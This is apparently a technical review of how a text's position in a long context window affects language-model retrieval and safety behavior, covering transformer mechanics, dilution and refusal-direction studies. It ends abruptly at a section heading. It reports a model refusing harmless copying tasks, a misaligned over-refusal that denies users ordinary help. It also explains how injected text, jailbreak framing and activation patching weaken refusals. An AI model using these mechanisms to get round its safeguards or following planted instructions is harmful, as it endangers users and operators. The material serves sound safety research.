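# How position within the context window affects whether safety behavior holds

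## What a context window holds and what "position" means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025) cites Google's estimate that 100 Gemini tokens make 60 to 80 English words. The model computes each new token from the tokens before it, and the context window is the full sequence it can read when it does so. The operator's rules, the user's request, documents, search results and the model's own earlier replies all lie in this sequence, some near the start and some near the end. Researchers have known for years that models may use a passage well or badly depending on its position. A narrower question is whether position also affects safety behavior, which here means declining harmful requests, keeping to the operator's rules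 and ignoring instructions planted in a document.

Context windows have grown much longer. Before 2023, developers often trained models on sequences of 512 to 2,048 tokens, according to *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). By November 2026, a million tokens had become standard, according to *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. On December 2, the company Subquadratic announced a model with a four-million-token window in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). The limit is strict. When McKinnon sent Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,105,498 tokens, Google's server returned an error that gave the maximum as 1,048,576. But *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) points out that a model that accepts a long input may not use all of it well.

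### Roles, rules and refusals

The model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens, although people see it as separate messages. A chat template, which is a fixed set of marker tokens, shows where each message begins and whether it comes from the system, the user, a tool or the assistant (the model itself). The system message normally comes first. It contains the system prompt (the operator's instructions) and any standing rules, which are instructions, such as prohibitions, that the operator wants followed for the whole session. Tool messages contain what a search, a file or a program returned.

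After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good conduct. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and still help with harmless ones. Researchers often detect refusals, or replies that decline a request, by their stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counts any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal, and uses a second model to judge separately whether the reply contains anything harmful. A reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful, for example if it wanders off the subject.

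The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. It should be measured separately for harmful and harmless requests, because otherwise a model that declined everything would look perfectly safe. Models can decline even harmless requests when the input is long. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber asked models to copy out a row of repeated words with one different word in it. GPT-4.1 declined 2.55% of the time, typically from about 2,500 words on, with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

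### One session as one sequence

In an invented example, a firm uses an agent, a model that works in steps and calls tools, to check contracts. The session has reached 40,000 tokens, and the model is about to reply.

| Text | Role | Tokens | Share of the way in | Tokens between its end and the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt with standing rules | system | 1–2,000 | 0–5% | 38,000 |
| Request to check a contract and the emails about it | user | 2,001–2,200 | 5–5.5% | 37,800 |
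| Plan and first tool call | assistant | 2,201–2,500 | 5.5–6.3% | 37,500 |
| The contract | tool | 2,501–32,500 | 6.3–81.3% | 7,500 |
| Second tool call | assistant | 32,501–32,700 | 81.3–81.8% | 7,300 |
| The emails | tool | 32,701–39,700 | 81.8–99.3% | 300 |
| Follow-up question | user | 39,701–40,000 | 99.3–100% | 0 |

The operator wrote 5% of this sequence and the user about 1%. Outsiders wrote the contract and the emails, which make up 92.5%. If one of them has planted text that the model may mistake for an instruction (a prompt injection), it is in that 92.5%. A harmful request from the user could appear near the start or at the very end.

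When a session outgrows the window, the agent's software usually uses compaction, which replaces the long context with a summary so the agent can keep working. The release page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an alternative for the company's coding agent, Codex, in which the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows. With either method, a passage can change position or drop out of the window without anyone choosing to move it.

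### What "position" can mean

The table contains several measures of position, and studies differ in which they use. The absolute token index counts from the start, so a rule at token 1,000 stays there however long the session runs. Relative depth is how far into the input a text lies, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end. The same rule is at 2.5% now and would be at 0.5% if the session grew to 200,000 tokens. Distance to the reply is the number of tokens between the text and the reply, and for this rule it would rise from 39,000 to 199,000 with that growth. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, place their test facts by relative depth, in steps of 10%. *Memory as a cache* (2026) instead plants a short key and its value a set number of blocks before the question, and reports distance.

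When input length is fixed, depth and distance give the same information, but when it varies they can change in ways that seem to conflict. For example, a warning at token 5,000 of a 10,000-token input has a depth of 50% and is 5,000 tokens from the reply. Adding 75,000 tokens before the warning and 15,000 after it puts it at token 80,000 of 100,000. Its depth rises to 80%, which is closer to the end in relative terms, but its distance from the reply grows to 20,000 tokens. If a tester then found that the warning had less effect on the model, the cause could be the later placement or the greater distance. It could also be dilution, the loss of influence a passage suffers as its share of the input shrinks, because the warning's share has fallen tenfold.

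Position can also mean message order or turn number, neither of which is measured in tokens. Message order is the sense that matters when two instructions conflict. The system prompt comes before the follow-up question however long the contract is. Turn number counts exchanges. The follow-up question belongs to the user's second turn, but a chat made of short messages might reach its hundredth turn in the same 40,000 tokens.

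Text has a position within its message as well as within the window. The last line of the contract is at the end of its message but only 81% of the way into the window. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculates how strongly each token can influence a network's output and finds a U-shaped curve, with high influence at both ends of the input. Smaller curves of the same shape appear inside any stretch with a boundary at each end, such as a document or a formatted block. Chowdhury measured this in small networks, and influence in this sense is not the same as accuracy. If the pattern holds in deployed models, the last line of a document may influence the output more than its depth in the window suggests.

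Position also means whether a text comes before or after the task line, the sentence that tells the model what to do. In most current models, each token can draw only on tokens before it, so the task line cannot affect how the model processes a document that precedes it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) a list of 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. When the question came only after the list, accuracy fell to 45.6% with the pair at the worst position in the list. When the question came both before and after the list, the model made no errors. Repeating the question hardly helped when the task was to answer questions from documents.

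### The lost-in-the-middle experiment

That document task is the origin of most later work on position. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 real Google queries for which a Wikipedia paragraph held the answer. They mixed that paragraph with 9, 19 or 29 other passages, which a search system had picked as relevant but which lacked the answer, and put the question at the end. Then they moved the answering passage and changed nothing else. The inputs were short by present standards: with 20 passages they averaged 2,946 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A reply counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. These are the results for 20 passages, in percent correct:

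| Model | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

The well-known curve of performance by position comes from tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did slightly worse with the answer in the tenth document than with no documents at all. Three terms describe this pattern. A primacy effect means text near the start of the input has more influence than its content warrants, and a recency effect means the same for text near the end. The lost-in-the-middle effect means a model uses text in the middle less well than text at either end.

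Even in 2023, the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Claude-1.3 varied by about 4 points across positions, while GPT-3.5-Turbo varied by 22. LongChat showed a strong primacy effect with almost no recovery at the end, and the smallest Llama-2 model showed only a recency effect. Part of the reason is how these networks pass information along.

### How much of the effect remains

The curve of retrieval performance by position changed shape as inputs grew longer. *HELMET* (2024) tested retrieval at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. It found that models usually retrieved text near the end best, and that in long inputs they often retrieved text from the middle better than text from the start.

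Strong models from 2025 onward have largely lost the weakness on plain lookup. In the standard test, called needle in a haystack, the tester plants one sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model for it. Hong and colleagues ran 18 models with the needle at 11 positions and saw no notable difference between positions, although accuracy fell as inputs got longer. Their employer, Chroma, works on retrieval software and had little to gain from finding that position didn't matter. McKinnon, who works at Google, scattered 20 invented snippets through the script of the sitcom *Friends*, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions about them at every length up to 92% of its limit. That test was easy because each fact was unique and nothing else in the script could be mistaken for it.

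Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran a fuller test, planting facts at ten depths in a text by Balzac at each of ten lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted the facts almost perfectly at all depths. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to about 80% at the exact middle. Claude Haiku 4.5 still showed a U-shaped accuracy curve, and its accuracy in the middle dropped to nearly 50% when questions required an inference from the planted facts. Position therefore still mattered for some commercial models, and the two affected were small, cheap ones of the kind that companies run in bulk.

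Training on long text seems to account for some of the improvement. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows one of the Hunyuan models through such training. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was worst at predicting the right answer when the needle was 30% to 80% of the way through, and the gap between those positions and the rest narrowed as training went on.

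The surrounding text matters too. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a whole task, a school mathematics problem, from the end of the input to the middle and filled the rest with padding (text that lengthens an input without changing the task). At 64,000 tokens, with solved problems as padding, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 8%. Three of four newer models stayed within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end. When the padding was unanswered problems, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, but the largest drops are far too large to be due to chance.

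Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers at the middle position matched the answer to one of the padding problems, so the models had often solved the wrong problem. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their normal accuracy at 8,000 tokens. The main difficulty seems to be telling which text is the task rather than finding text, and that difficulty is closer to what safety behavior involves.

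The best result so far comes from GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI tested it on MRCR v2, which, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) explains, fills a long conversation with identical user requests and asks for one particular reply. With eight such requests, Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. OpenAI reports one score for each range of lengths and doesn't break it down by position, but a score of 100% rules out lower accuracy in the middle for that range. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, thought that OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems of long inputs, which seems right for retrieval by the strongest models.

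### Why retrieval results need not carry over to safety

When a user asks a retrieval question, such as what Monica's favorite ice cream flavor is, the model knows what to look for and only has to match and copy. Safety behavior takes more than finding the right sentence. In the contract session, nobody asks about the standing rules. If one of them forbids sending contract terms outside the firm, and the user's follow-up question is a request for a draft email to the other side, the model has to apply that rule unprompted, from 39,000 tokens back, and judge whether the draft would break it. With a harmful request, the model has to recognize the harm and then decline, despite a general habit of doing what users ask.

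A model's success at one long-context task is a poor predictor of its success at another, even when neither task involves safety. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that retrieval of four planted strings succeeded in all 30 trials at every length tested, up to 28,000 tokens. But on a task that required six updates, each dependent on the one before, the small model Qwen3-8B fell from 30 correct trials out of 30 at 2,000 tokens to 10 at 28,000. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that a model can often retrieve and combine scattered text but still fail to refuse when the result is harmful. It found little sign of a lost-in-the-middle effect.

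Weak retrieval can also make a model's behavior either safer or less safe. A model that overlooks a harmful request in the middle of a document will not carry it out, and a test will record a safe reply, but a model that overlooks a standing rule in the same place will break it. Weak retrieval doesn't protect against planted instructions either, because text that a model uses badly may still affect what it does. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* argues similarly against cutting the middle out of long inputs, because a model can still use a passage that it has trouble using well.

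## Why transformers weigh early, middle and late text differently

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters the stack as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer updates every token's vector. Attention is the only operation in a layer that moves information from one token to another. Position bias must therefore arise in attention or in how its results build up across layers.

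### How information moves between tokens

In an attention step, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of each token that token can draw on, which gives one score per key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of the values. Each layer runs many of these units, called heads, in parallel.

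The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself, while the thousandth can attend to a thousand tokens, including itself.

A residual connection adds the result of attention to the token's old vector instead of replacing it. Part of a token's signal can therefore pass through every layer without going through attention. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector, so only the last token in the input can reach the prediction by this direct route.

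Many models also use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's index. Each pair rotates at its own rate. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. Another scheme, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance from each score.

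### Masking favors early text, distance decay favors late text

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the first full theory of how these parts interact. It treats a stack of attention layers as a network of paths. From the second layer on, a token draws on vectors that already contain material from earlier tokens, so the start of the input reaches the end both directly and through the tokens in between. The number of indirect paths grows with every layer. The paper proves that in a model with only masked attention layers, the first token's share of every later token's context approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. Softmax contributes to this because it never gives a token exactly zero weight, so it never closes a path.

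Some models let each token draw only on a fixed number of tokens just before it. In the theory, this slows the drift toward the first token but doesn't stop it.

Distance decay has the opposite effect, favoring recent text. With an ALiBi penalty of m per token, the weight on a token d places back falls roughly as e^(−md) within one layer. Wu and colleagues found that the combined weight over t layers is proportional to C(t+d, d) · e^(−md). The first factor counts paths and grows with distance, while the second shrinks. Their product peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. If m is 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 380 after 40, so a deeper network favors earlier text even with the same penalty.

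RoPE has a similar but much weaker effect. Wu and colleagues analyzed the slowest-turning pairs of numbers, which models seem to use most. These turn by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The exponent of the decay grows with the square of the total angle, so at 1,000 tokens it is a hundredth of its size at 10,000. The proof applies only if the slowest pair turns less than half a circle over the whole input, which at that speed limits the input to about 31,000 tokens.

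They also trained small attention-only networks to find an item's label in a list of eight item-label pairs. When the answer's position in the training data was random, deeper networks favored early pairs more strongly with every position encoding tested. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the training answers were at the first or last position and the network had a position encoding. Some of the lost-in-the-middle effect may therefore come from what models learn rather than how they are built.

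The theory doesn't match deployed models, whose output also depends on tokens after the first. Wu and colleagues left residual connections out of their proof, and two theories from 2026 include them.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose an input has four tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. This is roughly what a network does before training. After one layer, the last token's vector contains a quarter of each token.

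In the second layer, the last token averages four vectors that the first layer has already mixed. Token 1 makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its weight is therefore ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48. The other tokens' weights are calculated the same way.

| Influence on the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
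| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 25/48 (0.52) | 13/48 (0.27) | 7/48 (0.15) | 3/48 (0.06) |
| Two layers, half the signal carried by residuals | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

In the bottom row, a quarter of the signal skips attention in both layers, half goes through it once and a quarter goes through it twice. Token 4 gets all of the first part, a quarter of the second and 3/48 of the third, for a total weight of 0.39. The weight is now lowest on token 3 and rises toward both ends.

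Chowdhury extended this calculation to long inputs and any number of layers. Let x be a token's relative depth, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and H the number of layers. With attention only, the influence density (influence per unit of input length) is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, the formula equals 1 at every position, so position makes no difference. Adding layers quickly concentrates influence at the start. The formula gives the first tenth of the input 33% of the influence with two layers, 80% with four and 97% with six.

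If a share α of the signal goes through attention in each layer and the rest goes through the residual connection, the density becomes

ρ(x) = (1−α)^H · δ(1−x) + Σ C(H, r) · (1−α)^(H−r) · α^r · (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r−1)!

where the sum runs from r = 1 to H. The first term is the signal that skips attention in every layer, and δ(1−x) puts all of it on the very last token. Each term of the sum covers the signal that goes through attention exactly r times. Residuals make an enormous difference to the middle. With attention only, a token halfway through the input of a 24-layer network would have about 10^(−26) of the average influence, whereas the routes that mix residuals and attention keep the middle well above that.

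In this formula, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-last, then jumps at the last token. Because the jump applies only to that token, it would not help a longer reminder placed in the last paragraph. The formula describes untrained networks, though, and training changes the influence of late tokens.

### Tests before and after training

Chowdhury checked the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, by measuring how strongly a slight change to each input token affects the model's output. In inputs of 2,048 tokens, the untrained network had a U-shaped curve, and its ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the formula's. Removing RoPE made almost no difference. The theory predicts this because queries and keys point in random directions before training, and a random direction is still random after rotation. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use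 a different position encoding, had the same U-shaped curve.

The trained Qwen2-0.5B kept the U shape when tested on 200 texts. Its peak was about 1,000 times as high as its lowest point, compared with about 100 times before training. The recency effect also widened from one token to the last 10% to 15% of the input, where the question usually appeared.

To see how the model handled boundaries, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The trained model's influence curve had sharp spikes where one excerpt met the next, with a smaller U-shaped curve between each pair of spikes. The untrained network had no such spikes. Chowdhury attributes the small curves to the same geometry as the large one, but since they are absent before training, the model has to learn where the boundaries are.

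Chowdhury explicitly does not claim that the bias is insurmountable, or that influence measured this way equals retrieval accuracy. Some current models retrieve text from the middle almost perfectly, so training can evidently overcome whatever handicap the architecture creates. The middle never caught up in Chowdhury's training run, but that run lasted only 100 steps on 50 documents.

### A theory that fits trained models

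In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the signal in each layer of trained networks comes from attention and how much from the old vector carried by the residual connection. They use these measurements instead of assuming one fixed share for the residual connection. In their theory, the causal mask moves influence toward early tokens, a strong residual connection keeps it near the end, and a position encoding that favors nearby tokens also moves it toward the end. Together these three forces can produce a broad rise in influence at each end of the input. They point out that Chowdhury's version yields a rise only one token wide at the end.

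They compared their predictions with measured influence in ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. The error is the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the input's length. With 256-token inputs, the average error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 when the theory assumed that residual connections carried half of the signal, and 0.09 when it used their measured share. With measured shares, the error stayed between 0.04 and 0.16 at 2,048 tokens. The result also held when they measured influence by blanking out tokens one by one instead of calculating the effect of slight changes.

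A further experiment comes closer to showing cause. The researchers predicted which way influence would shift at each end of the input if they made attention 20% stronger or weaker, then tested this in six models. All 24 predictions were right about the direction, although four of the shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence is better for ALiBi models than for RoPE models, because the ALiBi predictions used only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured shares, while the RoPE predictions also needed the model's own average attention patterns.

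Neither theory makes the U shape inevitable. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example with a causal mask and a residual connection in which the middle token has 84% of the influence. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) conclude more generally that the mask can amplify early positions and residuals can preserve a late bias, but neither guarantees a U shape.

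Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position in short inputs influenced trained models at each layer. The recency effect grew with every layer, while the primacy effect was slight and faded. These results also conflict with a theory of masking alone, which predicts the reverse. The patterns stayed much the same when they scrambled the words, so the preference for recent tokens did not depend on the text's meaning.

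None of these studies tests refusals or rules, and their inputs are far shorter than a modern agent's session. The studies explain why a model might start out with a bias against text in the middle of its context. Direct tests are needed to show whether a particular model still has that bias and whether it affects safety behavior.

### Attention sinks

In most trained transformers, a large share of all attention goes to an "attention sink", the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went there. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average rose with model size, from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion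 one.

Softmax helps explain this because it makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token matches its query, so the weight has to go somewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend to none of them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key comes to match most queries, whatever the token is, and that its value is unusually small. A head that puts its weight there therefore adds almost nothing to the token it is updating.

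Barbero and colleagues argue that switching heads off is useful because repeated averaging would otherwise blur all tokens together. In Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the vectors of other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. In small models they trained themselves, attention sinks developed during training and were stronger when the training texts were longer.

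An untrained network spreads its attention evenly and has no sink, even though the first token already has great influence through indirect paths. This is evidence against Chowdhury's suggestion that the geometry of the mask is the true origin of sinks. Training creates the sink, and the mask makes the first position a natural place for it.

Designers can also remove sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate that can shrink a head's output toward zero, so the head no longer needs a token to absorb its spare attention. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models did better on long inputs. Heads seem to need some way to contribute nothing, and a gate can replace the sink that Barbero and colleagues had called necessary for using long contexts well.

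An attention sink is different from a primacy effect, although the two are easily confused. The sink's weight lies on one nearly empty token, so it does not increase attention to a prohibition 500 tokens into the system prompt. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) compared four designs and found that sink size and retrieval bias varied independently. This fits the mechanism but is weak support for it, because the models had only about a million parameters and failed to reproduce the known effect of gating.

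### The arithmetic of dilution

Dilution needs no position bias at all. It follows from the fact that attention weights add up to 1. If a passage has k tokens, each with w times the weight of a filler token, and the whole input has n tokens, the passage's share of attention is

kw / (kw + n − k)

If each token in a 50-token passage is weighted 20 times as heavily as a filler token, the passage counts as 1,000 units. In a 250-token input, the filler counts as 200 units, so the passage gets 83% of the attention. In a 32,000-token input, the filler counts as 31,950 units, and the passage gets 3%. These shares are the same whether the passage is at the start, in the middle or at the end.

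To keep its 83%, the passage would need a higher weight per token, and therefore a larger gap between its scores and the filler's. The gap is the natural logarithm of w.

| Input length (tokens) | Share at 20 times the filler's weight | Weight per token needed to keep 83% | Score gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 83% | 20 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 34% | 195 | 5.3 |
| 32,000 | 3% | 3,195 | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99,995 | 11.5 |

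The last column grows slowly, in line with the result in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) that the gap must rise with the logarithm of the input's length, n. But the gap cannot rise forever, because a transformer with a finite vocabulary has bounded scores. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves this bound and shows that every weight must therefore eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n.

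Measurements roughly follow this arithmetic. *LaPA²* (2025) found that attention to a fixed opening passage fell approximately in inverse proportion to the length of the text. This decline also matters for system prompts in long sessions. *LongGuard* (2026) found that growing filler drew safety classifiers' attention away from the unsafe passage.

A small share of attention doesn't always mean a small effect. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that diluting attention need not change a layer's output, because a later step rescales the vector. Rescaling can restore a faint signal if the filler contributes almost nothing. Filler that resembles the passage is harder to overcome because it competes for the same attention heads and adds similar signals. That fits the experiment in which padding made of solved mathematics problems led models to answer the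 wrong problem.

Models can also learn to produce large gaps between attention scores. The strongest models look up information almost perfectly in inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, which suggests that they have learned this or avoid the problem in some other way. Lookup is easier than following a standing rule, because the words of the question give the attention heads something specific to match. If no question refers to the rule, its scores may stand out much less.

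Some designs try to reduce dilution directly. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in very large collections to dilution. One remedy it studies multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the collection's size, so that the gap between scores widens as the input grows. Another first shortlists documents and leaves the rest out of the softmax.

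### Models with fewer attention layers

Some recent models have replaced most of their softmax attention, so these theories only partly apply to them. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, uses a method called Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers and has no separate position encoding. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with three such layers for every layer of full attention.

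These layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of separate keys and values for every token. At each new token, the layer looks up what the summary holds under that token's key and adds only the difference between that and the token's value, while older content gradually decays. An early rule can therefore fade through decay or be overwritten by later text, even though these layers don't use a softmax to spread attention over the whole input. The remaining full-attention layers can still access the rule directly. Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of where its attention goes.

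## Where in the sequence a model decides to refuse

Most refusals begin with a stock phrase, so the model is usually committed to refusing by its first few words. The information that triggers the refusal must therefore reach the last token before the reply, and the causal mask lets information move only from earlier tokens to later ones.

### What text after a request can change

Because of the mask, a token's vector in every layer depends only on the text up to that token. Adding a document after a request therefore does not change the request's vectors. If they mark the request as harmful in a short prompt, they still do in a prompt of a million tokens, as long as the text before the request stays the same.

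The last input token belongs to the chat template and can carry information from the whole input. In Llama 3, five template tokens follow the user's text: a marker that ends the message, three tokens that introduce the assistant, and a line break. Researchers call these post-instruction tokens. They are the same in every prompt, so if their vectors differ between a harmful and a harmless prompt, the difference must come from earlier text.

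Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens shares the input with a 30,000-token contract. The order of the two determines what can go wrong.

| | Request before the contract | Request after the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Can the contract change the request's vectors? | No | Yes |
| Distance from the request to the reply | About 30,000 tokens | A few template tokens |
| Request's share of attention, at 20 times the filler's weight | 3% | 3% |
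| Failure to expect | The harm signal is too weak where the reply begins | The request's vectors don't mark it as harmful |

Dilution is the same in both layouts. When the request comes first, the contract's tokens can also attend to it and may pass along some of the harm signal, which would partly make up for the distance. The mask therefore implies a different kind of failure for each layout, but finding out which layout has the lower refusal rate requires direct measurement in long prompts.

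Some requests are harmful only in combination with a document, such as a request to carry out whatever steps an attachment lists. If the request comes first, only the vectors of the attachment's tokens or later ones can represent the harm, because the model processes the request before it reaches the attachment.

Because of the causal attention mask, standing rules in a system prompt can change how the model represents the request that follows. A reminder of those rules after the request can affect only later tokens, including those where the reply begins.

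### Evidence that refusal depends on template tokens

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in the vectors of post-instruction tokens. They averaged the vectors for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a refusal direction, which they could add to a vector or remove from it. In 13 open chat models, removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Attack text placed after a request weakened the refusal direction and drew the attention of heads that contribute to it away from the request. The causal mask allows this because the post-instruction tokens come after the attack text and can attend to it.

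A signal at the template tokens could still be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models rely on that signal. The study used six open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length. When the request was harmful, many attention heads at the last input token shifted attention from the request to the template.

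They then used activation patching, which means running a model on one input while replacing some of its internal values with values from another input. Here they ran the model on a harmful request and took the replacement values from a harmless one. They scored how far the model moved toward compliance by applying a simple classifier to the last token's final vector. The classifier was 98.7% accurate in cross-validation. Replacing the template tokens' values in a few heads raised the score substantially. Replacing the request's values had much less effect in most of the models, even across many heads.

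The request may still be important, because the patch changed only the information available to the last token, and by then the other template tokens already contained information from the harmful request. The experiment supports the idea that the harm signal passes from the request to the template tokens, and that the last token gets it mostly from them.

Leong and colleagues also replaced the template tokens' values while the models wrote full replies. With the wording of the requests unchanged, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as they did under three published attacks, or more often. The difference was clearest in two Llama 3 models that had resisted some of those attacks well. The researchers call this dependence on the template "template-anchored safety alignment" and caution that other models may not have it.

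### Recognizing harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compares the last token of the user's request with the last token of the template. The work started from an observation, described in a LessWrong post about it, that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens are missing. This alone is weak evidence about where refusal arises, because a model without its usual template may continue the text instead of responding to it.

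Their main evidence comes from models' mistakes. When a model answered a harmful request, the vector at the last token of the request resembled those of other harmful requests, but the vector at the last template token resembled those of requests the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The researchers also checked neighboring tokens, but only the vectors at the last token of the request grouped requests by harmfulness in this way.

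Each position yields its own direction, and adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues asked the model, after a harmless request, whether the request could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

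A commenter on the post objected that the refusal direction had failed to make the model decline, because "No" is an answer here. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words that depend on the context. That leaves open whether models have any general representation of declining. The objection doesn't undermine the result for the harmfulness direction, which changed the model's judgment of the request.

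The harm signal can remain even when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal and tested it on persuasion prompts that had gotten past Qwen2's refusals. The detector classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Retraining models to accept harmful requests also left the signal largely unchanged. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* similarly found that attacks suppressed certain attention heads in early layers, while others in middle layers stayed active even when the attack succeeded.

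Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the signal from the request to the start of the reply. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then presented both with and without a role-play frame. Let r be the average difference between the harmful and harmless vectors without role-play, and δ the same difference with it. Their score is

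ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where the top line multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A score near 1 means the difference has kept its strength in the original direction, and a score near 0 means little of it is left there.

In three model families, when role-play stopped a model from refusing, the difference stayed strong at the request but was weaker at the template tokens that open the reply than in cases where the model still refused. Adding the missing difference back at those tokens restored refusals, which is causal evidence that the change there matters.

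The role-play frames had a persona before the request, a scenario around it and instructions after it, and the researchers tested all eight combinations of these parts. The causal mask guarantees that instructions after the request can't change the request's vectors. The persona and the opening of the scenario could have changed them, so the strong signal at the request is a real finding for those parts. Each part's effect depended on which others were present, and a part that had little effect alone could have a large effect in combination. The effects of text before and after a request may therefore not be additive.

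*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that even neutral instructions can make models of several types and sizes less likely to refuse harmful goals. Long agent sessions contain many such instructions.

### From short prompts to long contexts

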